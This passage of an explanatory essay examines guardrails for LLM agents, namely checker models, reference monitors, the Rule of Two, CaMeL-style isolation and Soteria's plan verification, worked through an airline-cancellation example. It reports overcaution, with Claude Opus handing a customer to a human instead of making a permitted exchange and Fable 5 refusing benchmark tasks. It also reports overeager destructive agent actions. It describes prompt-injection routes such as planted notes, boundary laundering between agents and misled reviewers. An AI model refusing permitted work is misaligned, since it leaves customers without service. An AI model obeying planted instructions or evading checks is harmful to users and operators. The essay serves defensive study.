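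Parker says this design prevents a web page from poisoning the critic directly. A page can still affect the critic indirectly, by misleading the planner about which action to propose. The critic is therefore best at catching actions that are clearly unrelated to the task, such as opening a banking site while shopping for a T-shirt. If a false review led the planner to choose the wrong T-shirt, the critic would probably miss it, because that action fits the user's goal. Google's post doesn't give error rates for the critic.

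OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. The *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, though it seldom does. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

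*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests of the kind that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. Comparing the 90.3% with auto mode's 83% on overeager actions doesn't show which design is better, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI made up its examples. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which people or automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

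### Compared with a person

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends partly on what the checker replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the checker with people who approve each action themselves. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and told them it was a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran.

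The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers became less careful over a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may pay more attention to an occasional substantial question than to a small one every minute.

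A careful engineer would probably catch more than 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Data from real use suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

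In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the checker is better than asking people to approve everything, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection, which the experiment with testers didn't cover.

### Adding facts that the agent did not supply

A checker can get more context without reading anything the agent or an outsider wrote. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode. Anthropic responded mainly by telling the checker more about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. It also added rules about which data may go where.

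Apollo then tested the new version of the checker on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which suggests that the extra facts helped in general. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rates don't predict how often the checker fails in ordinary use.

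The source of those facts matters. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code itself queries the version-control system for any such work and passes the result to the checker, so the agent can't misreport it. The checker also trusts only the remote repositories that the user had configured when the session began, and treats any that the agent adds to the settings later as outside destinations.

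The current version also reads a file of the user's standing instructions for the agent. The file gives the checker useful information about what the user wants, but anyone who can edit it can influence the checker.

### What no successes in 720 attempts can show

Anthropic's August report includes a prompt injection test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

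If the 720 failed attempts were independent, they would be good evidence that the true success rate is below about 0.4%, by the same arithmetic as for the 6,000 failed attempts in the public challenge. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike. If we count each of the 72 scenarios once, the bound is about 4%.

Neither bound covers an adaptive attacker. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for the models or the checker in the test.

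The result is also weak evidence about auto mode's checker, because the attacks almost never worked without it. With all permission checks switched off, the average success rate against the newest Claude models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The same attacks are a better test of a checker in Codex, where GPT-5.6 Sol was much more vulnerable. They succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures.

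Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, a researcher reported an attack, not among the 72 scenarios, that worked on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that the checker is a best-effort measure and that isolation is the real boundary.

### Deciding what to withhold

The four checkers differ in what they read largely because their developers trust different people.

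| Checker | Reads | Does not read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyGuard | Policy, conversation, tool calls and results | Parts of very long messages |
| Auto-review | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| Auto mode | User's messages, most tool calls, standing instructions, facts from the program | Agent's messages, tool results |
| User Alignment Critic | User's goal, metadata about the action | Unfiltered web content |

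Auto mode and Chrome's critic serve a trusted user, so the user's words can count as permission, and only text from outside needs to be withheld. PolicyGuard needs the company's records to check what customers say. Auto-review also serves a trusted user, but it reads tool results, which lets it see where a job number came from but also exposes it to planted text.

An operator could also run two checkers that read different material and require both to approve. That might catch more attacks, but each checker would add its own false blocks. Jing and colleagues tested two models that read the same evidence, using 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control rules. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one request. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard removed that error but blocked 171 lawful requests. The benefit could be larger for two checkers with different inputs.

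How far the airline's checker should trust a source depends on the claim. A customer's message is good evidence that the customer agrees to a cancellation, because nobody else can agree for them, but it is no evidence that a supervisor approved an exception. The checker also needs to see the agent's question, since a "yes" means little without it, but it should give no weight to the agent's statement that nobody has flown. It needs the booking date, the cabin and the status of each flight from the reservation record. The harness can pass on those fields and leave out any remarks that a customer could have typed.

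## Enforcing rules outside the model

A checker that reads only trustworthy records is hard to mislead, but if it is a language model, nobody can be sure how it will respond to an unfamiliar input. A more cautious approach is to assume that an attacker controls the model completely and ask which rules still hold.

If an attacker could dictate every tool call the airline's agent makes, they could cancel any reservation. They still couldn't pay with a card that isn't in the customer's profile, because software outside the model enforces that rule.

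*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this assumption into a threat model in which the language model is the adversary. It knows every rule and how the checker works, and it can split a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless. But it can't act without going through the checker, and it can't alter the checker or the rules. Engineers have to ensure that both of these limits hold. The checker also needs a record of earlier actions, since a limit on the size of each refund won't stop an agent from issuing ten small ones. The threat model covers both an agent with goals of its own and one that an attacker has taken over, because the check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed an action.

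### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out what such a check requires more than fifty years ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel led by outside experts how to do this safely. James P. Anderson (not the Ross Anderson who wrote about Satan's computer) reported the panel's conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). According to the study, the designers of commercial systems had assumed that any violation would be accidental, so the existing controls "are there to contain accidents or errors".

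The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user is allowed to do. It has three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

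Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. The hardware mostly suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf, so the check wasn't always invoked. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

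The same requirements can be applied to three ways of enforcing an agent's policy:

| Guardrail | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule in the prompt | No, the model may ignore it | No, other text can outweigh it | No |
| Checking model | Yes, if the harness sends it every action | Only partly, because it reads text that others can influence | No |
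| Permission check in code | Yes, if there is no other route to the data | Yes, if the agent can't edit it | Usually |

The conditions in the last row are easy to overlook. An agent can bypass a check inside the cancellation tool if it also has a general tool for editing the database. Coding agents are a particular problem because they can often run commands and edit files, possibly including the files that configure their own guardrails.

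A reference monitor also needs the right rule and accurate facts. The airline's cancellation tool could look up the reservation and refuse if the passengers had flown any part of the trip. It could then check the policy's other conditions, except whether travel insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling. Code can confirm that the customer has insurance, but the customer's word may be the only evidence of the reason. Anderson's design assumes that the system has reliably identified each user, so the tool should get the customer's identity from the website's login, not from the model.

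Teams of testers had broken into existing systems in every known attempt, but Anderson argued that even a failed attempt would not show whether a system was secure. A short check offers a different kind of evidence, because a person can read all of it.

### Nine ways to protect three secrets

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared guardrails in the prompt, on the input and on the output. They put three secrets, including a login token and a database ID, in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and used the most successful ones to write the next ten. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

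Deep and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. The table shows how many rounds passed before a reply scored at least 0.9.

| Defence | Rounds to a score of 0.9 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9 |
| Pattern filter and classifier on the input | 39 |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
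| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security instructions at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| Output filter alone | No leak in 500 |
| All defences together | No leak in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with the other defences, and found no leaks. They count 15,000 attacks in these runs, although six runs of 5,000 attacks each would total 30,000.

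They conclude that a model under attack can't enforce its own security. The other defences did worse as the attack went on. One of them, which repeated the security instructions at both ends of the prompt, had leaked only a fragment after 25 rounds but later collapsed in a single round, so a short test would have made it look safe.

The filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. The filter and the scoring both look for exact text from the prompt, so a filter that works as written will almost inevitably score zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could escape both. They also work partly for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. The test included only attacks, so it can't show how often the filter would block an honest answer.

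The claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also depends on what counts as breaking. Without the output filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.1, too low to include any of the secrets.

More importantly, the filter only keeps certain known strings out of replies, and no such list of strings would identify a wrongful cancellation. Even for secrets, Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of keeping them out of the prompt where possible. If a tool holds the database password and never passes it to the model, the model can't reveal it.

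### Giving the agent less power

Keeping the password from the model is an example of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions it needs. An agent answering a question about baggage doesn't need any of the airline's six tools that change the database. The harness can withhold them until a customer asks for a change, and then restrict them to that customer's bookings. An attacker who controlled the model could still cancel their own partly flown trip, but not anyone else's.

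The same limits reduce the damage from accidental mistakes. An agent that misreads a reservation number can't cancel another customer's booking if the tool accepts only the customer's own reservations. But someone has to predict what each job will need, and a parent calling about an adult child's ticket may have to wait for a human employee because the tool won't accept the child's reservation.

A sandbox applies the same principle to programs by limiting the files and network addresses they can reach. But it can't detect misuse of the actions it allows. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a hijacked agent can still email confidential data if the sandbox permits email. A sandbox wouldn't help the airline much, because the agent would make a wrongful cancellation through a tool it is supposed to use.

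### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple way to decide which powers an agent can safely combine. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised by a person or by "another reliable means of validation". The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Stealing data through a prompt injection requires all three parts of the trifecta, because the attacker has to get instructions in and the data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak case. Meta's version also covers agents that do damage by changing something.

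The airline's agent has all three properties too. The table shows what would happen if the airline removed each one.

| Property removed | What the agent could do | What the airline would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | Process forms with fixed choices, without reading anything a customer wrote | Most of the reason for using a language model |
| Sensitive data | Answer general questions about fares and rules | The ability to look up a booking |
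| Changing state or communicating | Prepare a cancellation for an employee to approve | Speed and staff time |

The last option seems the most practical, but it matters who approves the cancellation. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm each booking or payment. This works because the assistant serves the user, who is trusted. At the airline, asking the customer to confirm would protect them if a planted note led the agent to cancel a trip they wanted to keep. It wouldn't stop a dishonest customer, who would just confirm. The approval has to come from an employee or a check in the cancellation tool.

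The agent also communicates externally whenever it replies to the customer. If it can read other people's bookings, a customer may be able to get it to reveal them without changing the database. Letting the agent read only the customer's own records prevents this.

An agent can sometimes change which properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, the agent searches the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it reads internal data. Starting a new session can also help, but only if no untrusted text carries over, for instance in notes the agent saved for itself.

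Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it doesn't address agents' own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted files can still delete the wrong one. Human approval is also fallible, as Anthropic's experiment with testers showed. Ross McKerchar writes in an article for the security company Sophos that companies often deploy agents with all three properties of the lethal trifecta.

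### Separating the planner from untrusted text

The Rule of Two treats an agent as a single unit. Another option is to divide the agent, so that one model reads untrusted text and another chooses actions. Willison proposed such a design, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output and refers to it only by placeholders, such as "email summary 1".

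This stops an attacker from using a web page to give the planner instructions, but the attacker can still corrupt the data that the planner's actions use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and designed a system called CaMeL to address it. In their example, which Willison (2025) retells in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

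The privileged model turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
title    = extract("document Bob wants", notes)
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. The task then proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the notes, so the attacker's text can't influence the program.
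2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with the people who may read them. Because other people can edit the notes, it treats them as untrusted.
3. For each "extract" line, the interpreter sends the notes to the quarantined model. The answer must fit a fixed format, such as an email address. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the quarantined model has no tool for doing so. At worst, it returns the wrong title or address.
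4. The interpreter records that the title and the address came from the notes. It fetches the document and labels it with its permitted readers, here the user and Bob.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the arguments and their labels. The policy is a function written in Python, and the airline's or user's engineers can make it as strict as they like. If the address belongs to Bob, the interpreter sends the email. If the attacker has substituted their own address, the policy blocks the call or asks the user.

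The Dual LLM pattern has no equivalent of the last step, so it would have sent the document to the attacker.

CaMeL guarantees that text from outside can't add a new action to the program, although it can still alter the values that an approved program uses. The interpreter and the policies act as a reference monitor, since every tool call goes through them and neither model can change them. They are far smaller than a language model but can still contain errors. Other researchers have found that the interpreter sometimes loses track of where a value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL checks each call against its policies only as the call happens, and adds a check of the whole program before it runs.

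CaMeL is designed for trusted users, so it is a poor fit for the airline. The customer's message would go straight to the privileged model, and a dishonest customer could get it to write a program that cancels a partly flown trip. The only protection would be a policy on the cancellation tool. CaMeL would be more useful against the planted note, as long as the policy didn't accept anything from a remarks field as proof that nobody had flown.

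### When agents pass text to one another

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent coordinates a database agent and a notification agent. The user asks the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

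The database agent and the coordinator follow their programs and ignore the instruction. The coordinator then sends the notification agent a request that includes the summary and its planted instruction. The notification agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the instruction and writes a program that also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read the data.

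### Labels and smaller jobs

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before it has seen any results. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner work step by step and see the results that are safe to show it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it labels each piece of data with two facts, who may read it and whether it is trusted. The second label can also be a list of everyone who might have written the data. When the agent combines data *x* and *y*, the labels combine too:

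readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

If Bob, Carol and the user may read one file, and Bob, Dan and the user may read another, then only Bob and the user may read a summary of both. But anyone who could write to either file might have influenced the summary.

A program can then enforce two rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and may send information only to people allowed to read it. On their own, these rules would make most agents useless, because reading a single email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore hides the untrusted parts of a tool result in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

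Some tasks require the planner to know something about the hidden text. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of their last three emails contains a meeting request. A quarantined model reads the emails and can answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker could cause a false "yes" but couldn't fit an instruction into the answer. The operator can decide whether to accept this small amount of untrusted information.

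Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded, compared with 21 against a version of FIDES that hid untrusted text but didn't enforce the rules. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could still reveal a variable. When FIDES enforced the rules, no attack succeeded. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. In a real system, the operator has to work out which fields an outsider can write to, and a single mistake could let an attack through.

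A simpler option is to give the agent a smaller job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects several ways to do this. The patterns "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks", according to a passage of the paper that Willison quotes.

For the airline, this could mean a model that only sorts each message into one of a dozen types of request, such as a cancellation or a baggage question. An ordinary program would then handle the request. An attacker with complete control of the model could only pick the wrong type, and the program would still apply the cancellation policy. But a customer with an unusual problem would get no help from the model.

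### What isolation costs

The main objection to isolation is that it limits agents' ability to read something unexpected and act on it, which is what makes them useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. They used no policies, so their results reflect only the effect of keeping untrusted text from the planner.

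| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

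No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The task results are for runs without an attack. Fable 5's results cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. It refused the rest, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

The two older models lost about half their usefulness with CaMeL, while the newer ones lost much less. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to keep shrinking as models get better at planning ahead. That seems plausible, but the loss also depends on the type of task. On 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 fell only from 87.5% to 82.1% with CaMeL, while Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%. Most failures occurred because the task turned out, partway through, to need a step that the agent's program didn't include.

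On this test, an operator using GPT-5.5 would have given up 13 percentage points of task completion for no measured gain in security. The benefit would come from attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, and a small experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that it is real. CaMeL let through 1.8% of both the static and the adaptive attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.3% of both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Revising the attacks didn't make them more successful, as expected if the planner never reads them, though the attacker had a limited budget. Task completion again fell substantially, from 77.2% to 52.6% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 63.2% to 28.1% on Gemini.

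An operator might reasonably choose a weaker defence if it lets the agent complete more tasks. On newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor, which uses a model to filter what the agent reads. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. The filter is the better choice for an assistant that looks up restaurants, but for one that can make bank transfers, even a 2.5% attack success rate might be too high without a policy on the transfer tool.

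CaMeL also costs more to run. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Somebody must write and maintain a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that in a company with hundreds of tools these policies will become inconsistent. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first convincing defence that didn't just add more AI, but he was uneasy about expecting ordinary users to think about security policies.

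Some of the lost usefulness is unavoidable, because a few legitimate tasks look just like attacks. With its rules enforced, FIDES on GPT-4o completed 52.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If an outsider could have written the file, no system can both follow those instructions freely and guarantee that they didn't come from an attacker. On office tasks, where the right actions seldom depend on what the agent reads, completion fell only from 75.0% to 59.0%. A better model raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

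The isolation already in use, such as the Codex sandbox or Replit's separation of development and production databases, tends to be simpler. Tallam and Miller suggest varying the restrictions with the risk. An agent could read open data after a basic check, ask for confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and pass the full set of checks before sending money or email.

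The airline could follow the same approach. Putting the rule about flown trips in the cancellation tool would barely reduce the agent's usefulness, because the agent is never supposed to cancel those trips. Isolating the model from everything customers write would reduce it far more, since the model's job is to talk with customers. Enforcing consent would have an intermediate effect. The airline could show the details of a booking on its own website, with a button to confirm them, and have the booking tool require that confirmation. The tool could then check that the customer had agreed without relying on any model's reading of the conversation.

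## Checking a plan before it runs

A rule inside the cancellation tool applies to each cancellation separately, when the agent requests it. That is enough for the rule about flown trips, but it helps less when the problem comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a customer wants to cancel one booking and make another. The agent cancels the first, then finds that the customer's profile has no valid payment method for the second. The customer has lost their seat, even though the policy allowed every action that went through.

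An agent's plan is the sequence of tool calls it intends to make, including branches and data dependencies. If the agent writes the plan in a form that a program can analyse, the program can examine every step before the first one runs.

### What a whole plan adds

Many rules are about order, such as checking whether any flights have been flown before cancelling a booking. A checker that keeps a record of earlier calls can enforce these one action at a time. Rules about what must happen later are harder for it to enforce. Computer scientists call a rule that something bad must never happen a safety property, and a rule that something required must eventually happen a liveness property. One liveness rule for office agents is that after writing a file, the agent must read it back to confirm the result. When the agent proposes the write, the checker has no grounds to block it, because the read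 isn't due yet. It can detect a missing read only when the agent stops, after the file has changed. A program that has the whole plan can check beforehand whether every path to the end includes reading the file back after writing it.

Checking early also saves work. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that helps a company's security staff, who may cut a computer off from the network only with approval from a response team. If the agent's plan has no approval step, an action-by-action check will block the disconnection only after a long investigation. A plan check rejects the plan at the start, when the agent can still add the missing step and nothing needs undoing.

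The main difficulty is that an agent often can't know all its steps in advance. *ActGuard* (2026) argues against fixed plans because later actions depend on results the agent hasn't seen yet. Adding branches to the plan for different results helps, but only for results its author anticipated. Somebody also has to write the rules in formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, warns that translating a policy from ordinary language can introduce errors.

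### Checking against rules and checking against a plan

Guardrails can use plans in two ways that are easy to confuse. A program can check a plan against rules to confirm that the plan is permitted, or it can check the agent's actions against a plan to confirm that the agent is doing what it was supposed to do.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which deals with robots controlled by language models, gives an example that distinguishes the two. A delivery robot could safely drive to either of two destinations, but its operator authorised only one. A plan to drive to the other satisfies every safety rule, so only a comparison with the authorised mission would catch it. The opposite failure is also possible. An agent that follows the airline's faulty cancellation plan exactly, without checking for flown flights, would pass any comparison of its actions with the plan.

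Rules therefore suit cases where the operator knows what must never happen, while a reference plan suits specific requests from a trusted user. Some systems use both.

### How Soteria rejects a cancellation plan

He and colleagues, whose formula for the flown-flight rule is the example used so far, built Soteria to verify a plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model first drafts formulas from the written policy and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the formulas and add any that are missing. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 24 formulas for the airline.

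Besides order, the formulas can require that a value come from a particular source. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make it up. Each tool also has a contract that states what must be true of its inputs and what will be true of its output.

When a customer makes a request, the planner, another language model, writes the plan as a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, and a condition called a guard can determine whether the plan may take it. The verifier works out which facts are certain at each state. In simplified notation, for a transition from state *s* to state *s′*,

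facts(*s′*) = facts(*s*) ∧ *g* ∧ *e*

where *g* is the guard and *e* is what the action establishes, according to the tool's contract. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier can assume only that one of their sets of facts holds. For the faulty cancellation plan, the facts build up like this:

| State | What the plan does there | What is certain on arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
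| Look up | Fetches the reservation | The request names a reservation |
| Check age | Computes the hours since booking | The plan has that reservation's record |
| Check rules | Cancels if 24 hours or fewer, otherwise refuses | As above, and the plan has the hours since booking |
| Cancel | Calls the cancellation tool | As above, and the hours are 24 or fewer |
| Done | Stops | As above, and the reservation is cancelled |

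The verifier uses these facts for three checks:

1. Every tool call must meet its contract.
2. The plan must not get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and at every branch at least one guard must be true. The faulty plan passes, because the hours are always either at most 24 or more than 24.
3. Every possible run must satisfy every policy formula.

For the last check, the verifier logs the calls that each route through the plan would make, with their order, arguments and results. On the route that ends in a cancellation, the log contains one cancellation and no flown-flight check. The formula requires that a flown-flight check on the same reservation return "true" before the cancellation, so this route violates it and the verifier rejects the plan. The route that ends in a refusal satisfies the formula because it contains no cancellation.

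The planner receives a message naming the formula that failed and tries again. Adding a check for whether anyone has flown isn't enough if the plan doesn't use the result, because the tool's contract doesn't guarantee that the result will be "true" and the verifier can't assume it. The repaired plan has to branch on the result and cancel only where the guard establishes that nobody has flown.

The planner has eight retries. Soteria also has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures to make planning easier. A larger plan can call these sub-plans like tools. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the library reduced the typical plan from 11 states to 8. Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans with the library and 38 of 60 without it.

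If the retries run out, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan. The agent sees the plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps and is free to depart from it, even if it is fully verified. Soteria therefore also has a monitor that tests each proposed call against the formulas before the call runs. The monitor is an ordinary program that searches the record of calls, so it adds almost no delay. When it blocks a call, the flowchart shows the agent how to continue. Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can make only the calls in a fully verified plan.

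### What the verified plan contributed

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: the 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 office and file-handling tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. They compared it with an agent that had only the written policy and with three published guardrails. One guardrail uses a second model as a judge, and the other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, check rules as the agent runs.

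Soteria had no violations on any task with any model. None of the other four systems kept to the rules on more than 93% of tasks in any test. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation. "Best alternative" is whichever of the other four systems did best.

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
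| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Part of the gain comes because the plan prompts an overcautious agent to act. On the retail tasks that required a change, Opus without a guardrail called the expected tool only 57% of the time. In one case it identified the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It made the exchange when given a plan that specified it.

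On Toolathlon, Soteria again had the highest rate of tasks completed without a violation, but some agents finished less work. Counting tasks completed with violations, Opus finished 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria, while Haiku fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. These drops give a rough idea of how much work the rules prevent, but they don't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless. Soteria is also expensive in conversations because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task cost about 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 3.1 cents for the unguarded agent.

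To separate the effects of Soteria's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the 50 airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini violations | GPT-5.4-mini success | Gemini 3 Flash violations | Gemini 3 Flash success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
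| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model. With sub-plans, nearly every GPT-5.4-mini plan passed verification, but there were still 12 violations, so most of them probably occurred when the agent departed from its plan. Proving a plan correct has limited benefit if the agent is free to ignore it. The monitor also accounts for the largest rise in success, since a task doesn't count as a success if the agent broke the rules to finish it.

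Because He and colleagues never ran the monitor without a verified plan, their results can't show how much the monitor needs one. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, using the same specifications translated into its format. When they ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing Soteria only three planning retries, Soteria succeeded on an average of 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. For that model, the plan may do little to help complete tasks, although AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run and Soteria had none.

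The 100% figure shows that the monitor enforces its formulas, but not that the formulas match what the airline meant. He and colleagues counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works as designed will almost inevitably score 100%. While auditing the results, they also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones, so these particular tasks helped improve the formulas. An airline starting from a new policy would probably have some errors left in its formulas.

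Nobody attacked Soteria in these tests. The simulated customers followed the benchmark's scripts, and no one planted anything in the records.

### Rules about where data came from

CaMeLoT adds plan checking to CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection. It checks the whole program that CaMeL's privileged model has written against a set of rules before the first tool call.

It does so in four steps:

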